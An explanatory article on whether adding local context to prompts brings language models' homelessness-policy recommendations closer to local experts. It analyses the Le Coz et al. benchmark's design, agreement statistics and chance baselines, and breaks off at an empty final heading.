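# Local context in prompts and language models' agreement with local experts on social policy

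## Why social policy advice depends on the place

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It works from a prompt, which contains a person's question and any instructions that a company or researcher has added before it. People now ask these programs about social policy, such as how a city should spend a housing grant, or whether a charity with money for one project should open a shelter or pay people's rent.

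Social policy decisions apply to a particular place, which a prompt may or may not mention. Local context is the information in a prompt about that place, from the bare name of a city to a page about its rents, laws and politics. Researchers have begun to test whether adding it brings a model's recommendations closer to those of people who work on the problem there. The most direct test is *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which gave language models dilemmas about homelessness policy from Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend (Indiana) and Macau and, for three of the four cities, compared the models' choices with those of local experts.

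### A question without a place

The answer to "When does the tax year end?" depends on the country. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), a test made up of such questions, includes this example. A neighbour would know which country the asker meant, but a model often has only the words of the prompt. It can ask which country is meant, list the answers for several countries, reply in general terms, or give one country's answer as if it were the only one.

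Whether a model assumes one country's rules depends partly on how strictly the prompt requires a single answer. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models 60 short questions about public rules, on subjects such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. Without further instruction, 37.1% of the answers from American models and 44.4% of those from Chinese models relied on one country's rules. When the researchers told the models to give only one answer, the shares rose to 75.6% and 71.7%, and for questions in English the country was mostly the United States. The instruction gave no information about place and only ruled out replies that left the matter open.

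Someone who asks which of four programmes to fund wants one of the four, and any choice depends on assumptions about what flats cost, what the law permits and who will pay. If the prompt leaves those things out, the model has to rely on whatever its training data make likely. People who grade the answers face a similar problem when they lack this background. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) found that giving evaluators the missing background could reverse the ranking of two models.

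### Four ways of supplying local context

The simplest way to add local context to a prompt is to name the place. For Johannesburg, Le Coz and colleagues added two sentences. One gave the city and country, and the other was "Please try to take the location into account for your analysis." Neither sentence describes conditions in Johannesburg, so anything local in the answer must come from the model's training data, which probably covers some places much better than others. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) covers 57 papers and reports, of which 49 deal with the United States, one with Spain and none with South Africa. The review's subject is narrow, and models are trained on far more than research papers, but the count gives some idea of the imbalance.

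A fuller prompt describes local conditions, so the model needs to recall much less. One of the Barcelona dilemmas in the homelessness study mentions 24 million in European Union recovery money, a plan for 92 prefabricated flats, neighbours worried about gentrification, and a city election a year away. But this gives the writer of the prompt some influence over the answer, because a description that mentions the neighbours' worries and omits the length of the waiting list points toward a different choice than one that includes both. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, worked at the country level, asking four models to divide a fixed social budget for Spain and for Germany.

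The studies that directly test policy choices supply local context by naming or describing the place. The evidence on the other two methods, attaching local documents and writing in the local language, comes from related tasks.

Attaching documents usually means retrieval, in which software searches a collection and pastes the passages it finds into the prompt. Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, tested this with 947 policy documents about artificial intelligence and a small open model. On 300 questions, the model's accuracy score was 0.581 without the documents and at best 0.605 with them. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 0.777 without documents. Some of the failures would matter a good deal in social policy. Laws in different countries share vocabulary, so the search sometimes fetched a passage from the wrong country, and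 the model then attributed it to the country in the question. When the collection lacked the relevant document, the search tended to return a related but outdated text, and the answer could be confident and wrong. The experiment is weak evidence of how a leading model would handle a city's actual housing plan, but it does show that adding documents to a prompt doesn't guarantee an answer that reflects local knowledge.

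Writing a prompt in the local language rarely identifies a single place. French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries, as Mor-Lan and colleagues point out. Using the local language also does not reliably make a model's answers reflect local differences. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), researchers had models estimate how people in different societies would judge everyday behaviour, then repeated the exercise for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. Every model still estimated less variation between societies than the survey had measured. Those judgements concern manners, and results for policy may differ. Le Coz and colleagues wrote all their dilemmas in English, so their results do not show whether asking in Catalan or Zulu would have increased agreement with local experts.

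### Why the best option differs between cities

Debates about homelessness return to a handful of policies:

- Housing First offers people a permanent home without first requiring sobriety or treatment, together with health and social services.
- Emergency shelter provides a temporary bed and basic necessities.
- Rent vouchers cover part of a tenant's rent, usually in a privately owned flat.
- Harm reduction lowers the dangers of drug use, for example with clean needles or overdose care, without requiring people to stop.
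- Enforcement uses police, fines and clearances against people who sleep or camp in public.

Some social policy advice applies in many places. Willison (2026), in *The Future of American Homeless Policy*, calls low-barrier housing, with whatever services a person needs, the most effective way to reduce homelessness. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also favours long-term housing over short-term emergency measures in its toolkit for governments. The idea developed in more than one country. Sam Tsemberis developed Housing First, which takes this approach, in the United States in the early 1990s, while Finland had begun its own effort to reduce homelessness in the 1980s, according to Housing First Europe's *Systems Perspective Policy and Practice Guide* (2022). A model that recommended Housing First everywhere would be giving advice similar to that of respected sources.

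The OECD leaves the order of priorities to each country's circumstances. The non-profit ABD (2026) calls Housing First a proven solution in its guidelines, but also asks local authorities to consider emergency, transitional and supported housing, particularly for people who need to stabilise gradually. A policy that works well in general may be unlawful, unfunded or infeasible in a particular city.

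Advice on homelessness depends on local law. Under a 2023 High Court judgment published by LawLibrary, Johannesburg must provide temporary accommodation, within its resources, when an eviction would otherwise leave people homeless. A court ordered the city to pay R12.3 million in damages after it pleaded that it had "no available resources", according to Daily Maverick's *Court slams City of Johannesburg for failing to provide temporary shelter* (2025). In the United States, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling in a case from Grants Pass, Oregon, lets local governments arrest people for sleeping outdoors even when no shelter bed is free. The two rules cover different situations, eviction from a building and sleeping in the open, but they place very different demands on a city that wants to move people along.

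Legal authority varies just as much. In the United States, most federal money for homelessness goes through local bodies called Continuums of Care. Willison estimates that about 70% of them are outside government, and they cannot issue building permits or change zoning, the rules on what can be built where. City governments can, but they have no general duty to make a homelessness plan. *Cities, Zoning, and the Fragmented Response to Homelessness* (2023), a Boston University Initiative on Cities report that Willison co-wrote, found that 46 of the 100 largest cities had none. In Britain, local authorities covered by the Homelessness Act 2002 must have a homelessness strategy, according to the housing ministry (MHCLG) in *A Toolkit for Developing Homelessness Strategies and Action Plans*. So "allow more apartment buildings" may be sound advice for an American city council but useless to a local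 charity.

In South Africa, departments of social development, rather than housing departments, are responsible for homelessness. The City of Johannesburg's *Homelessness Policy* (2024) accordingly leans toward shelters, social work, job training and reuniting people with their families. A recommendation to expand shelter there could mean adding overnight shelters, which charge by the night and mainly serve people who earn some money on the street, or "programmatic" shelters, which take vulnerable people for up to three months and require them to join programmes.

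Advice also depends on local housing stock and budgets. A rent voucher helps only if a landlord has a flat available at a rent the voucher covers. If there are few such flats, more vouchers may push rents up, a risk mentioned in the voucher option of the Barcelona dilemma. The same dilemma lists Housing First as one use for European recovery money. In the United States, however, a 2025 executive order directed the federal housing department to stop funding Housing First programmes, so a charity in South Bend could be convinced by the evidence for the approach and still need to find other funding.

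Local rules also affect whom a policy leaves out. On one night in December 2025, volunteers counted 43.2% more people sleeping rough in Barcelona than in 2023, according to Arrels Fundació's *1,982 people sleeping on the streets of Barcelona* (2025). The charity wants services to stop depending on municipal registration, and it wants the city to change the rules of its Social Emergency Committee so that people living on the street can also get social housing through it. Under the rules Arrels describes, Barcelona could open more social housing without reaching the people counted. A Catalan homelessness law might change their situation, but it still awaited approval in July 2026, according to Ara's *Homelessness grows and spreads through Barcelona* (2026). A model given only the city's name might not take any of this into account.

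### The Capability Approach

Local facts narrow the options but don't settle which is best. To decide that, Le Coz and colleagues turned to the Capability Approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. In this approach, the measure of a policy is what people are able to do and be, and money and goods are means to that end. Sen stressed that what people can do with the same resource depends on their circumstances. For example, a voucher worth half the rent helps someone get a home only in a city where landlords are willing to accept it.

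Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities that every society ought to protect. Five are closely related to homelessness. Life means being able to live a life of normal length. Bodily health includes adequate food and shelter. Bodily integrity means being able to move about freely and being safe from violent assault. Practical reason is the ability to form one's own idea of a good life and plan for it. Affiliation is the ability to live with other people and show concern for them, with the self-respect that comes from being treated as their equal.

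A guarded dormitory can do a lot for life, health and bodily integrity, especially in winter, but it may do little for practical reason if staff decide when residents sleep and what courses they attend. Affiliation is easy to overlook because counts of beds don't measure it. Arrels reports that people evicted in Barcelona in 2025 often lost their belongings and the neighbourhood ties that supported them, and many ended up farther from the services they used. Moving someone from a dangerous park to a safe hostel across the city may therefore improve one capability and damage another.

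Nussbaum's list includes no rule for weighing one capability against another in such cases. Two people who accept all ten capabilities can still rank the same four policies differently, because one gives priority to preventing deaths this winter and the other to making sure people still have homes in five years.

### Change, closeness and quality

When a prompt names the place, a researcher can ask whether the model's answer changed, whether it moved closer to local experts' answers, and whether the advice improved. These questions are easy to confuse. For example, a model that mentions Johannesburg's courts only after the city is added to the prompt looks better informed, but it may recommend the same policy as before or a worse one.

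Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, separate change from closeness with a little arithmetic. Let B be a model's answer to a question in English with no country mentioned, R its answer after the prompt changes, and H the answers of the people it should resemble. If d measures the distance between two answers on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

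- change = d(R, B)
- gain in closeness = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

The gain in agreement cannot be larger than the change in a model's answers, since an answer that moves by 0.1 can get at most 0.1 closer to the local answer. The gain can also be zero or negative. Wedgwood and colleagues used local languages to ask models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.137 on average, but their distance from the survey respondents' answers went from 0.337 to 0.341. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers ended up 0.012 closer, and Qwen3-235B's ended up 0.034 farther away. Someone who measured only how far the answers moved would have concluded that all three models were adapting to their audience.

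Whether the advice improved is harder to establish, because it requires a standard that neither the model nor the experts supply. Part of the question is factual, since advice that relies on the wrong country's law is worse, and a local expert is likely to notice the error. Local people also know things that no statute records, which makes their agreement worth having. For example, Daily Maverick reports that one of Johannesburg's offers of temporary accommodation consisted of shelter beds that other people already occupied.

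Local opinion can also be mistaken. When the Boston University researchers surveyed American mayors in 2021, only 32% saw zoning and land-use rules as a significant obstacle to addressing homelessness. The researchers consider those rules the most powerful tool cities have for lowering housing costs, and the lack of affordable housing the main cause of homelessness. Mayors are not the scholars and practitioners whom Le Coz and colleagues consulted, but they know their cities. A model whose answers moved toward the mayors' would score higher on local agreement but give worse advice if the researchers are right about zoning.

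## How the same dilemmas were put to models and local experts

Le Coz and colleagues gave models and local experts a short description of a dilemma and four policies to choose from, so that their answers could be compared directly. They assembled 170 of these dilemmas into a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. If they had asked an open question, such as what Barcelona should do about homelessness, they would have received essays, and someone would have had to judge whether two essays recommended the same thing.

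A model's concrete choices can suggest different views from its answers to general policy questions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), language models leaned left on a Swiss questionnaire with 75 policy questions. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, their votes were closest to the recommendations of centrist parties. A charity that wants to know which project a model would fund should probably describe the projects to it rather than ask for its views on welfare.

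### How GPT-4.1 wrote most of the dilemmas

The researchers wrote one dilemma by hand, about Barcelona's housing shortage, in consultation with experts on homelessness. It served as a template and as a standard for judging the others. GPT-4.1, a model made by OpenAI, then wrote 40 local dilemmas for each of the four cities, plus 10 universal dilemmas, which concern no particular city. Each of the 170 dilemmas has four policy options, for a total of 680 policies.

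GPT-4.1 wrote the dilemmas that local experts would answer. In each one, a non-profit organisation has to make a decision, such as how to spend emergency housing money or whether to put medical outreach ahead of job training. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to act as a public policy expert and to think like a local expert with many years of experience. They also gave it Nussbaum's ten capabilities, rules on length and tone, and examples of good output. Each dilemma needed at least 80 words of background on local conditions, such as the city's population, political disputes and budget. GPT-4.1 could use a documented situation or make up a plausible one, but the researchers told it to avoid unlikely events, such as large-scale violence in an area with little crime.

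GPT-4.1 also labelled each policy with the capabilities it mainly restores. In one Johannesburg dilemma, it labelled a supervised site for drug use with "life" and "bodily health", and a surge in policing with "bodily integrity". The labels let the researchers compare the capabilities that models and experts favour, as well as the policies they pick.

The researchers and domain experts then removed duplicate dilemmas, corrected factual errors and had GPT-4.1 rewrite incomplete scenarios. They also checked that no capability dominated the options, since a model would almost inevitably favour health if most of the policies were about health.

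### The Barcelona recovery-funds dilemma

Le Coz and colleagues published one prompt in full, for the first Barcelona scenario. It starts with an instruction to act as an expert policymaker and propose a top policy. The model must give the number of its choice in square brackets, followed by a brief justification.

Then comes the dilemma. Barcelona has 24 million euros of European Union recovery money for urgent housing innovation. City planners want to spend part of it on APROP, a programme that builds small flats from shipping containers, and put up 92 of them near Plaça de les Glòries within 18 months. Critics would prefer permanent Housing First placements, or rent vouchers in neighbouring towns where rents are lower. Residents worry about gentrification and about losing their community gardens. A non-profit called Habitat Digne BCN has to recommend one plan before the city freezes the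 money, and the options are:

- **Modular housing.** All the money goes into 92 container flats of 30 square metres on land the city owns. Rough sleepers with chronic illnesses have priority, and social workers support residents on site for up to five years.
- **Housing First.** Two-thirds of the money buys existing flats in nearby municipalities such as Santa Coloma and Sant Adrià. The rest guarantees rent to private landlords so that tenants can sign ordinary leases.
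- **Vouchers.** The money pays for 600 temporary vouchers worth 40% of the median rent, along with job coaching meant to lift people above the poverty line within two years.
- **Community land trust.** An organisation led by residents buys the disputed plots at Glòries and builds 50 cooperative flats there, with urban farms and studios on the ground floor.

The published prompt doesn't include the capability labels, but it shows the influence of Nussbaum's list. The land trust option mentions pollinator gardens and art therapy, apparently to cover capabilities such as living in relation to the natural world. A city housing department probably wouldn't describe a project that way.

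No calculation can show which option is best. The vouchers would reach the most households, but each one pays for less than half a typical rent and eventually runs out. The modular flats would house far fewer people, though probably people in greater danger. The Housing First option doesn't give a number of homes, so anyone who picks it has to guess how many flats 16 million euros would buy.

The wording also treats the options unequally. Only the voucher option contains a warning, about rising rents. The background mentions gentrification as an objection to the modular flats, but no drawback is stated for Housing First or the land trust. An expert in Barcelona could supply the missing objections from experience, while a model would have to draw on its training data.

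### Real and invented details

The dilemma mixes fact and fiction about APROP, a real programme. In Ajuntament de Barcelona's *APROP Allotjaments de PROximitat Provisionals* (2018), the city council announced a pilot of 92 homes on three sites in different districts, at a cost of 5.3 million euros. The dilemma also has 92 homes, but on a single site.

A real APROP block also stands at Glòries. According to Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Second block of industrial-built APROP housing completed at Glòries* (2022), it has 42 homes and cost 5.77 million euros, or about 137,000 euros per home. The modular option in the dilemma costs about 261,000 euros per home, nearly twice as much, even though most of the real flats have two bedrooms and are considerably larger. The real block houses families and other people at risk of social exclusion for up to two years.

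The researchers allowed GPT-4.1 to write plausible fiction, so a mixture like this doesn't break their rules, though they don't say whether this scenario is the one they wrote by hand. But it could affect the comparison. An expert who remembers the real block might reject the modular option as overpriced, while a model that takes the figures as given would have no such reason to reject it. The score would then count a disagreement about the facts of the case as a disagreement about policy.

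Land ownership raises a similar problem. The modular flats would go on land the city already owns, while the land trust would use the recovery money to buy plots at Glòries. If these are the same plots, much of the money would go to the city. Someone who works in housing in Barcelona would probably notice this and might rank the land trust lower because of it.

GPT-4.1 and a Barcelona expert ranked different policies highest in the city's first scenario, and the researchers later compared the two choices in a simulation.

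### The tasks, the models and the city instruction

Each model picked a single policy in one task and ranked all four from most to least preferred in the other. The two tasks differed only in their opening instruction. Ranking reveals disagreements that don't show up in a single choice, because two judges can both put Housing First at the top and still disagree about whether vouchers are second-best or worst.

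For some tests the researchers added the two-sentence city instruction to the opening. The Johannesburg version begins, "This decision scenario is set in the city of Johannesburg in South Africa." The instruction gives a universal scenario a location it otherwise lacks. A local scenario already describes the city, so the instruction adds almost no information and mostly tells the model to pay more attention to that description.

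The researchers tested six models, listed here by number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Models with more parameters are often more capable. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' parameter counts, so those given for the two GPT models are estimates.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B Instruct | IBM | 8 billion | Short |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | OpenAI | 8 billion | Four steps |
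| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Mistral AI | 47 billion | Short |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Meta | 70 billion | Short |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | Short |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 1.8 trillion | Four steps |

All six came out between late 2023 and spring 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them.

The two GPT models had to summarise the dilemma, identify the capabilities that each policy restores, weigh the pros and cons, and then give and justify an answer, with reasoning limited to 150 characters per step. The other four models didn't get these steps (last column of the table), so if GPT-4.1 and Llama choose differently, the cause could be the model or the prompt. The four-step prompt also instructs the GPT models to think in terms of capabilities, which an ordinary user seeking advice would be unlikely to ask for.

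The order of the options may also influence a model's answers. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models tended to pick the first of four options in multiple-choice tests, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned toward the last. The usual remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders. According to *GYROval* (2026), this is the only workable remedy for models that researchers reach through a company's servers and that reply in text. Neither telling the model that the order is random nor asking it to reason step by step removes the bias.

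Le Coz and colleagues don't report shuffling the options. In the Barcelona example, modular housing is listed first, so a model's preference for the first option would favour it. People also tend to favour the first items in a written list. If the experts saw the policies in the same order, this shared preference could raise their agreement with the models regardless of the policies' content.

### What the local experts did

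The experts are scholars or practitioners who know the situation in their city and work closely with non-profits there. Each ranked the four policies in 10 of the city's 40 local scenarios, from 1 (most preferred) to 4 (least preferred). The researchers told them to use their knowledge of the subject and the city, along with their own ethical judgment. They also told them that there was no single correct answer, so a model that disagrees with an expert is not necessarily wrong.

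The first version of the study, in September 2025, had one expert per city. This made disagreements hard to interpret, because an answer that differed from the Johannesburg expert's could reflect the model's misunderstanding of the city or just one person's opinion. In the January 2026 revision, Le Coz and colleagues added rankings of the local scenarios from a second expert in each of Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend. They could then report inter-expert agreement, meaning how often the experts agreed with each other. If two people who know the same city often disagree, a model can't be expected to match either of them every time.

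Experts ranked the policies in only 30 of the 160 local scenarios across the four cities. They ranked none in Macau's 40 scenarios, so researchers can use those to test whether models agree with one another, but not whether they agree with local experts.

Experts also ranked the policies in the 10 universal scenarios. The revised study reports three experts for this comparison, the same number as the original panel of one per city, so the second experts apparently ranked only local scenarios. Agreement between experts therefore means something different in the two sets, because two people from the same city judge each local scenario about that city, while people from different cities judge the universal scenarios, which name no city. Le Coz and colleagues suspect that each expert pictured the place they know when judging the universal scenarios. If so, those judgments still reflect the experts'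 own cities.

All the dilemmas were in English, which the researchers acknowledge is not the most widely spoken language in every city they studied. The effect of the prompt's language seems to depend on the model. In the Swiss referendum experiment, researchers asked models about each proposal in four national languages, and the consistency of a model's votes across languages ranged from 50% for Mistral to 98% for GPT-5.4. A Barcelona charity might therefore get quite different advice from some models, but not others, if it asked in Catalan instead of English.

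### GPT-4.1 as author and test subject

The most obvious objection to the design is that GPT-4.1 took a test it had mostly written. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found some support for this concern when they had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding. They scored each model relative to the others, and compared its scores on its own test with its scores on a test written by people. On average, the models' relative scores were 0.103 higher on their own tests in mathematics and 0.058 higher in language understanding.

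Le Coz and colleagues reply that choosing among fixed options is a different task from writing them. GPT-4.1 wrote four policies for each dilemma without marking any as correct, and the experts then made their own rankings, so the model had no answer key to reproduce.

Yuan and colleagues' results give this reply some support. Most of the advantage they found, 67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, came from errors in the answer key. A model would record a wrong answer as correct, then get credit for making the same mistake when it took the test. That can't happen when people supply the rankings. The rest of the advantage came from the models' choice of subjects and style of writing, which could still affect the homelessness study.

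Writing style probably has little effect here. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had GPT-4.1 and two other models write texts. All three models then translated the texts, and a separate program scored the translations. When the texts were in languages with relatively little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, GPT-4.1 ranked about a quarter of a place higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts. This advantage disappeared when the texts were in English. Translation is a very different task from choosing a housing policy, but the homelessness dilemmas are also in English, so there is little reason to think GPT-4.1 matched the experts just because it recognised its own prose.

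The reply is less convincing about the content of the dilemmas. Experts could rank only the policies that GPT-4.1 had generated or that the researchers had approved after review. For example, an expert might agree with Arrels about municipal registration and consider that the most urgent change. It was not among the options for the recovery money, so the expert might rank Housing First at the top instead. If a model also chose Housing First, the study would record agreement, even though the two might have given completely different advice if asked an open question.

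GPT-4.1 also decided which local facts to include. The reviewers could correct a wrong figure, but a missing fact is harder to notice, even an important one. When GPT-4.1 didn't know about a local law or a failed project, the dilemma probably left it out, and none of the six models, including GPT-4.1, lost points for not knowing about it. The benchmark is therefore better at testing how models weigh the local facts they are given than at testing whether they know the city.

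The capability labels have a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 proposed them, and the researchers used them to compare GPT-4.1's priorities with those of the experts. Housing First, for instance, could be labelled as restoring either bodily health, because it provides shelter, or practical reason, because it gives people control over their lives. A different label would change which capabilities an expert appears to favour, even if the expert made the same choices.

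To measure the effect of authorship, researchers could have local experts write some of the dilemmas and check whether GPT-4.1 agrees with other experts less often on those. The present benchmark has only one hand-written dilemma, which is too few for that comparison.

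## How often the model and local experts agreed

In the local scenarios, GPT-4.1 chose the same policy as the local experts about half the time. Guessing would produce a match in only one scenario out of four, and the experts often disagreed with one another too. The comparison is small, since the experts in each city ranked the options in only ten local scenarios.

### Two measures of agreement

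Le Coz and colleagues used one measure for first choices and another for whole rankings. Top-choice agreement is the share of scenarios in which two judges rank the same option first. If GPT-4.1 and an expert do so in five scenarios out of ten, their top-choice agreement is 50%, however they rank the other options.

Kendall's tau covers all four options. Four policies form six pairs, and the two judges put each pair either in the same order or in opposite orders:

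- tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / 6

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and reversed rankings have a tau of −1. Unrelated rankings average 0.

Suppose two judges rank the options for Barcelona's recovery money like this:

| Rank | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Housing First | Housing First |
| 2 | Vouchers | Land trust |
| 3 | Modular housing | Modular housing |
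| 4 | Land trust | Vouchers |

Both judges put Housing First above each of the other three policies, so they agree on three pairs. They disagree on all three pairs among vouchers, modular housing and the land trust. Tau is therefore (3 − 3) / 6 = 0, even though the judges would recommend the same policy.

Two judges can also have a high tau but different first choices. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking reverses one pair, which changes tau by one third. If Judge B had copied Judge A's list but put vouchers just above Housing First, tau would be (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67, yet the two judges would recommend different policies. A charity with money for one project would care more about the first choice, while tau is a better measure of whether two judges weigh the options in a similar way.

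The two measures are related, because judges who share a first choice automatically agree on three pairs. If their rankings are otherwise unrelated, tau averages 0.5 in the scenarios where the first choices match and −0.17 in the others. Top-choice agreement of 50% therefore produces an average tau of about 0.17 by itself, and only a higher tau suggests that the judges also agree on how to rank the other options.

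### GPT-4.1 and the local experts

The first version of the study compared GPT-4.1 only with experts in Johannesburg and South Bend, and the revised version added those in Barcelona. The table shows top-choice agreement in the local scenarios, with tau in brackets.

| City | GPT-4.1 and one expert (first version) | GPT-4.1 and two experts (revised version) | The two experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
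| Barcelona | – | 50% (0.32) | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 50% (0.20) | 55% (0.28) | 50% |
| South Bend | 60% (0.10) | 50% (0.22) | 20% |

Agreement with one expert over ten scenarios would be a multiple of 10%, so the revised numbers, which include 55%, are presumably averages over the two experts. If GPT-4.1's results with the original experts stayed the same, it matched the new expert in six of the ten scenarios in Johannesburg and four of the ten in South Bend.

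By the same arithmetic, GPT-4.1's tau is 0.34 with the new South Bend expert, compared with 0.10 with the original one. GPT-4.1 would then have matched the new expert's first choice less often than the original expert's, but its overall ranking of the four options would have been closer to the new expert's. In the first version, Le Coz and colleagues took the low tau in South Bend as a sign that GPT-4.1 and the expert had different priorities, despite often recommending the same policy. That may have been true of the original expert, but it doesn't seem true of local experts there in general.

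In the revised version, GPT-4.1 and the experts agreed mostly on first choices. In South Bend, tau was 0.22, barely above the 0.17 that 50% top-choice agreement alone would produce. In Johannesburg, tau was 0.28, compared with 0.20 from top-choice agreement alone. Only Barcelona's tau of 0.32 is a clear sign that GPT-4.1 and the experts also ranked the remaining policies similarly.

In the ten universal scenarios, which name no city, GPT-4.1 matched the Johannesburg expert 20% of the time, the Barcelona expert 40% and the South Bend expert 60%. The three experts agreed with one another 33% of the time, with a tau of 0.07. The first version compared only the Johannesburg and South Bend experts, who agreed 40% of the time, with the same tau. The revised table gives no tau for GPT-4.1 and the Barcelona expert, so the 0.07 may still cover only the Johannesburg and South Bend experts.

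Le Coz and colleagues noted in the first version that GPT-4.1 agreed somewhat more with the experts in the Global North, but the evidence for this is weak. In the universal scenarios, GPT-4.1 matched the South Bend expert six times and the Johannesburg expert twice. If it were equally likely to match either expert, a gap at least that large would occur about 17% of the time. In the revised local results, its agreement was highest in Johannesburg.

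### Guessing and sampling error

Someone who picked one of the four policies at random would match an expert 25% of the time on average, but chance can change the score a lot in a set of ten questions. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, calculated how often people and models reach a given score by chance. With four options, a random guesser has about an 8% chance of scoring at least 50% on ten questions, and less than a one in ten million chance of doing so on 100 questions.

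The first version's result for Johannesburg, five matches out of ten with one expert, is therefore only modest evidence that GPT-4.1 did better than guessing, and even weaker evidence of how much better. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying agreement rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 19% to 81%.

Researchers often calculate such intervals with a shortcut based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues (2025) advise against this for small tests of language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The shortcut happens to work for five matches out of ten. But for the South Bend experts, who agreed in two scenarios out of ten, it gives a range from −5% to 45%, and agreement can't be negative. An exact calculation gives 3% to 56%, so the South Bend experts might agree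 with each other about as often as the experts in the other two cities do, and the low figure could come from an unlucky choice of scenarios.

The tau values are just as uncertain. Over ten scenarios, the average tau for two judges with unrelated rankings would fall between about −0.3 and 0.3 in 95% of cases. Both local values in the first version, 0.20 and 0.10, are within that range.

The results are more convincing when combined. Across three cities with two experts each, the revised percentages amount to 31 matches out of a possible 60. Random guessing would produce 15 on average. Given how often these experts agreed with each other, it would produce 31 or more less than once in 20,000 attempts. GPT-4.1 clearly agreed with the experts more often than chance would explain.

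But a general sense of which homelessness policies are weak could be enough to produce these agreement rates, without any understanding of the city. If GPT-4.1 and all the experts rejected the same two policies in every scenario, perhaps because those options were vague or obviously too small, and each chose at random between the other two, GPT-4.1 would match each expert 50% of the time, and the experts would match each other just as often. In Barcelona and Johannesburg, both rates were almost exactly 50%.

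### The highest possible score

GPT-4.1 could not have reached 100% in any of the cities, because no choice can match two experts who disagree. Let *a* be the share of scenarios in which the two experts choose the same policy. An adviser can match both of them in those scenarios but at most one of them in the rest, so the highest possible average is:

- *a* + (1 − *a*) / 2 = (1 + *a*) / 2

This comes to 75% in Barcelona and Johannesburg and 60% in South Bend. An exact copy of one expert would get the same scores, since it would always match that expert and would match the other in a share *a* of the scenarios.

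GPT-4.1's 50% in South Bend looks better when compared with the highest possible score there. It was 71% of the way from guessing to that maximum, compared with 60% in Johannesburg and 50% in Barcelona. With so few scenarios, the order of the cities means little, but the comparison shows why the same percentage in two cities doesn't mean equal performance.

The scenarios in which both experts made the same choice are the most informative, because two people who know the city reached the same answer independently. If the reported percentages are plain averages over the two experts, they give a rough idea of how GPT-4.1 did in those scenarios. In Barcelona, its score of 50% means ten matches out of a possible 20. The experts disagreed in five scenarios, which could supply at most five matches. At least five more must have come from the five scenarios where the experts agreed, each of which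 adds two matches if GPT-4.1 made the same choice. GPT-4.1 must therefore have matched both experts in at least three of those five scenarios.

By the same reasoning, it did so in at least three of five scenarios in Johannesburg and at least one of two in South Bend. That makes at least seven successes in 12 scenarios in total. Random guessing would average three, and would reach seven or more only about 1.4% of the time. This is better evidence for GPT-4.1 than the overall percentages, because there is some reason to think that one answer was best in these scenarios. However, the experts may have agreed because the answer was easy, in which case a well-read outsider might have done equally well.

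### Why matching expert consensus is a weak standard

Le Coz and colleagues conclude in the revised version that GPT-4.1 agreed with local experts at least as often as the experts agreed with each other. The figures support this, with rates of 50% for the model and 50% for the experts in Barcelona, 55% and 50% in Johannesburg, and 50% and 20% in South Bend. Comparing a model with people in this way is sensible in principle.

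The standard becomes easier to meet as the experts agree less with each other. In South Bend, the two experts agreed 20% of the time, while a random guesser would average 25% agreement with them and would match or exceed that 20% about 78% of the time. GPT-4.1 did much better than a typical guesser there, but meeting a standard that random guessing usually meets can't show that a model is as good as an expert.

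Disagreement between experts also makes it easier to match at least one of them. Elangovan and colleagues point out that if two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, a coin toss will always match one of them. The homelessness scenarios have four options, so when two experts disagree, a random choice matches one of them half the time.

The effect appeared in real medical data on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had examined each image, and the majority's answer counted as correct. Three other radiologists gave that answer about 95% of the time on clear images, where the five were unanimous or nearly so, but only 63% of the time on disputed images, where the five had split three to two. For medical devices visible in the X-rays, the radiologists' score fell from 0.98 on the clear images to 0.72 on the disputed ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Four AI models averaged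 about 0.76 on the disputed images, so they appeared slightly better than the radiologists. On the clear images, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 scored more than 0.22 below the radiologists.

A model can also exceed expert consensus just by knowing the most popular view. Suppose half of the homelessness experts in a city favour Housing First, and the rest divide equally among the other three policies. A model that always recommends Housing First will match half of the experts. Two experts chosen at random will match each other only a third of the time:

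- (1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)² = 1/3

The model scores higher than the experts even if it has no information about the reasons for any of the policies, because whenever experts are divided, always choosing the most popular answer produces more agreement with them than they have with one another. Knowing the popular answer is useful to a charity that wants conventional advice. But experts who disagree because their colleagues have overlooked something would score lower than the model, and their advice might be the most valuable.

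### A stricter test

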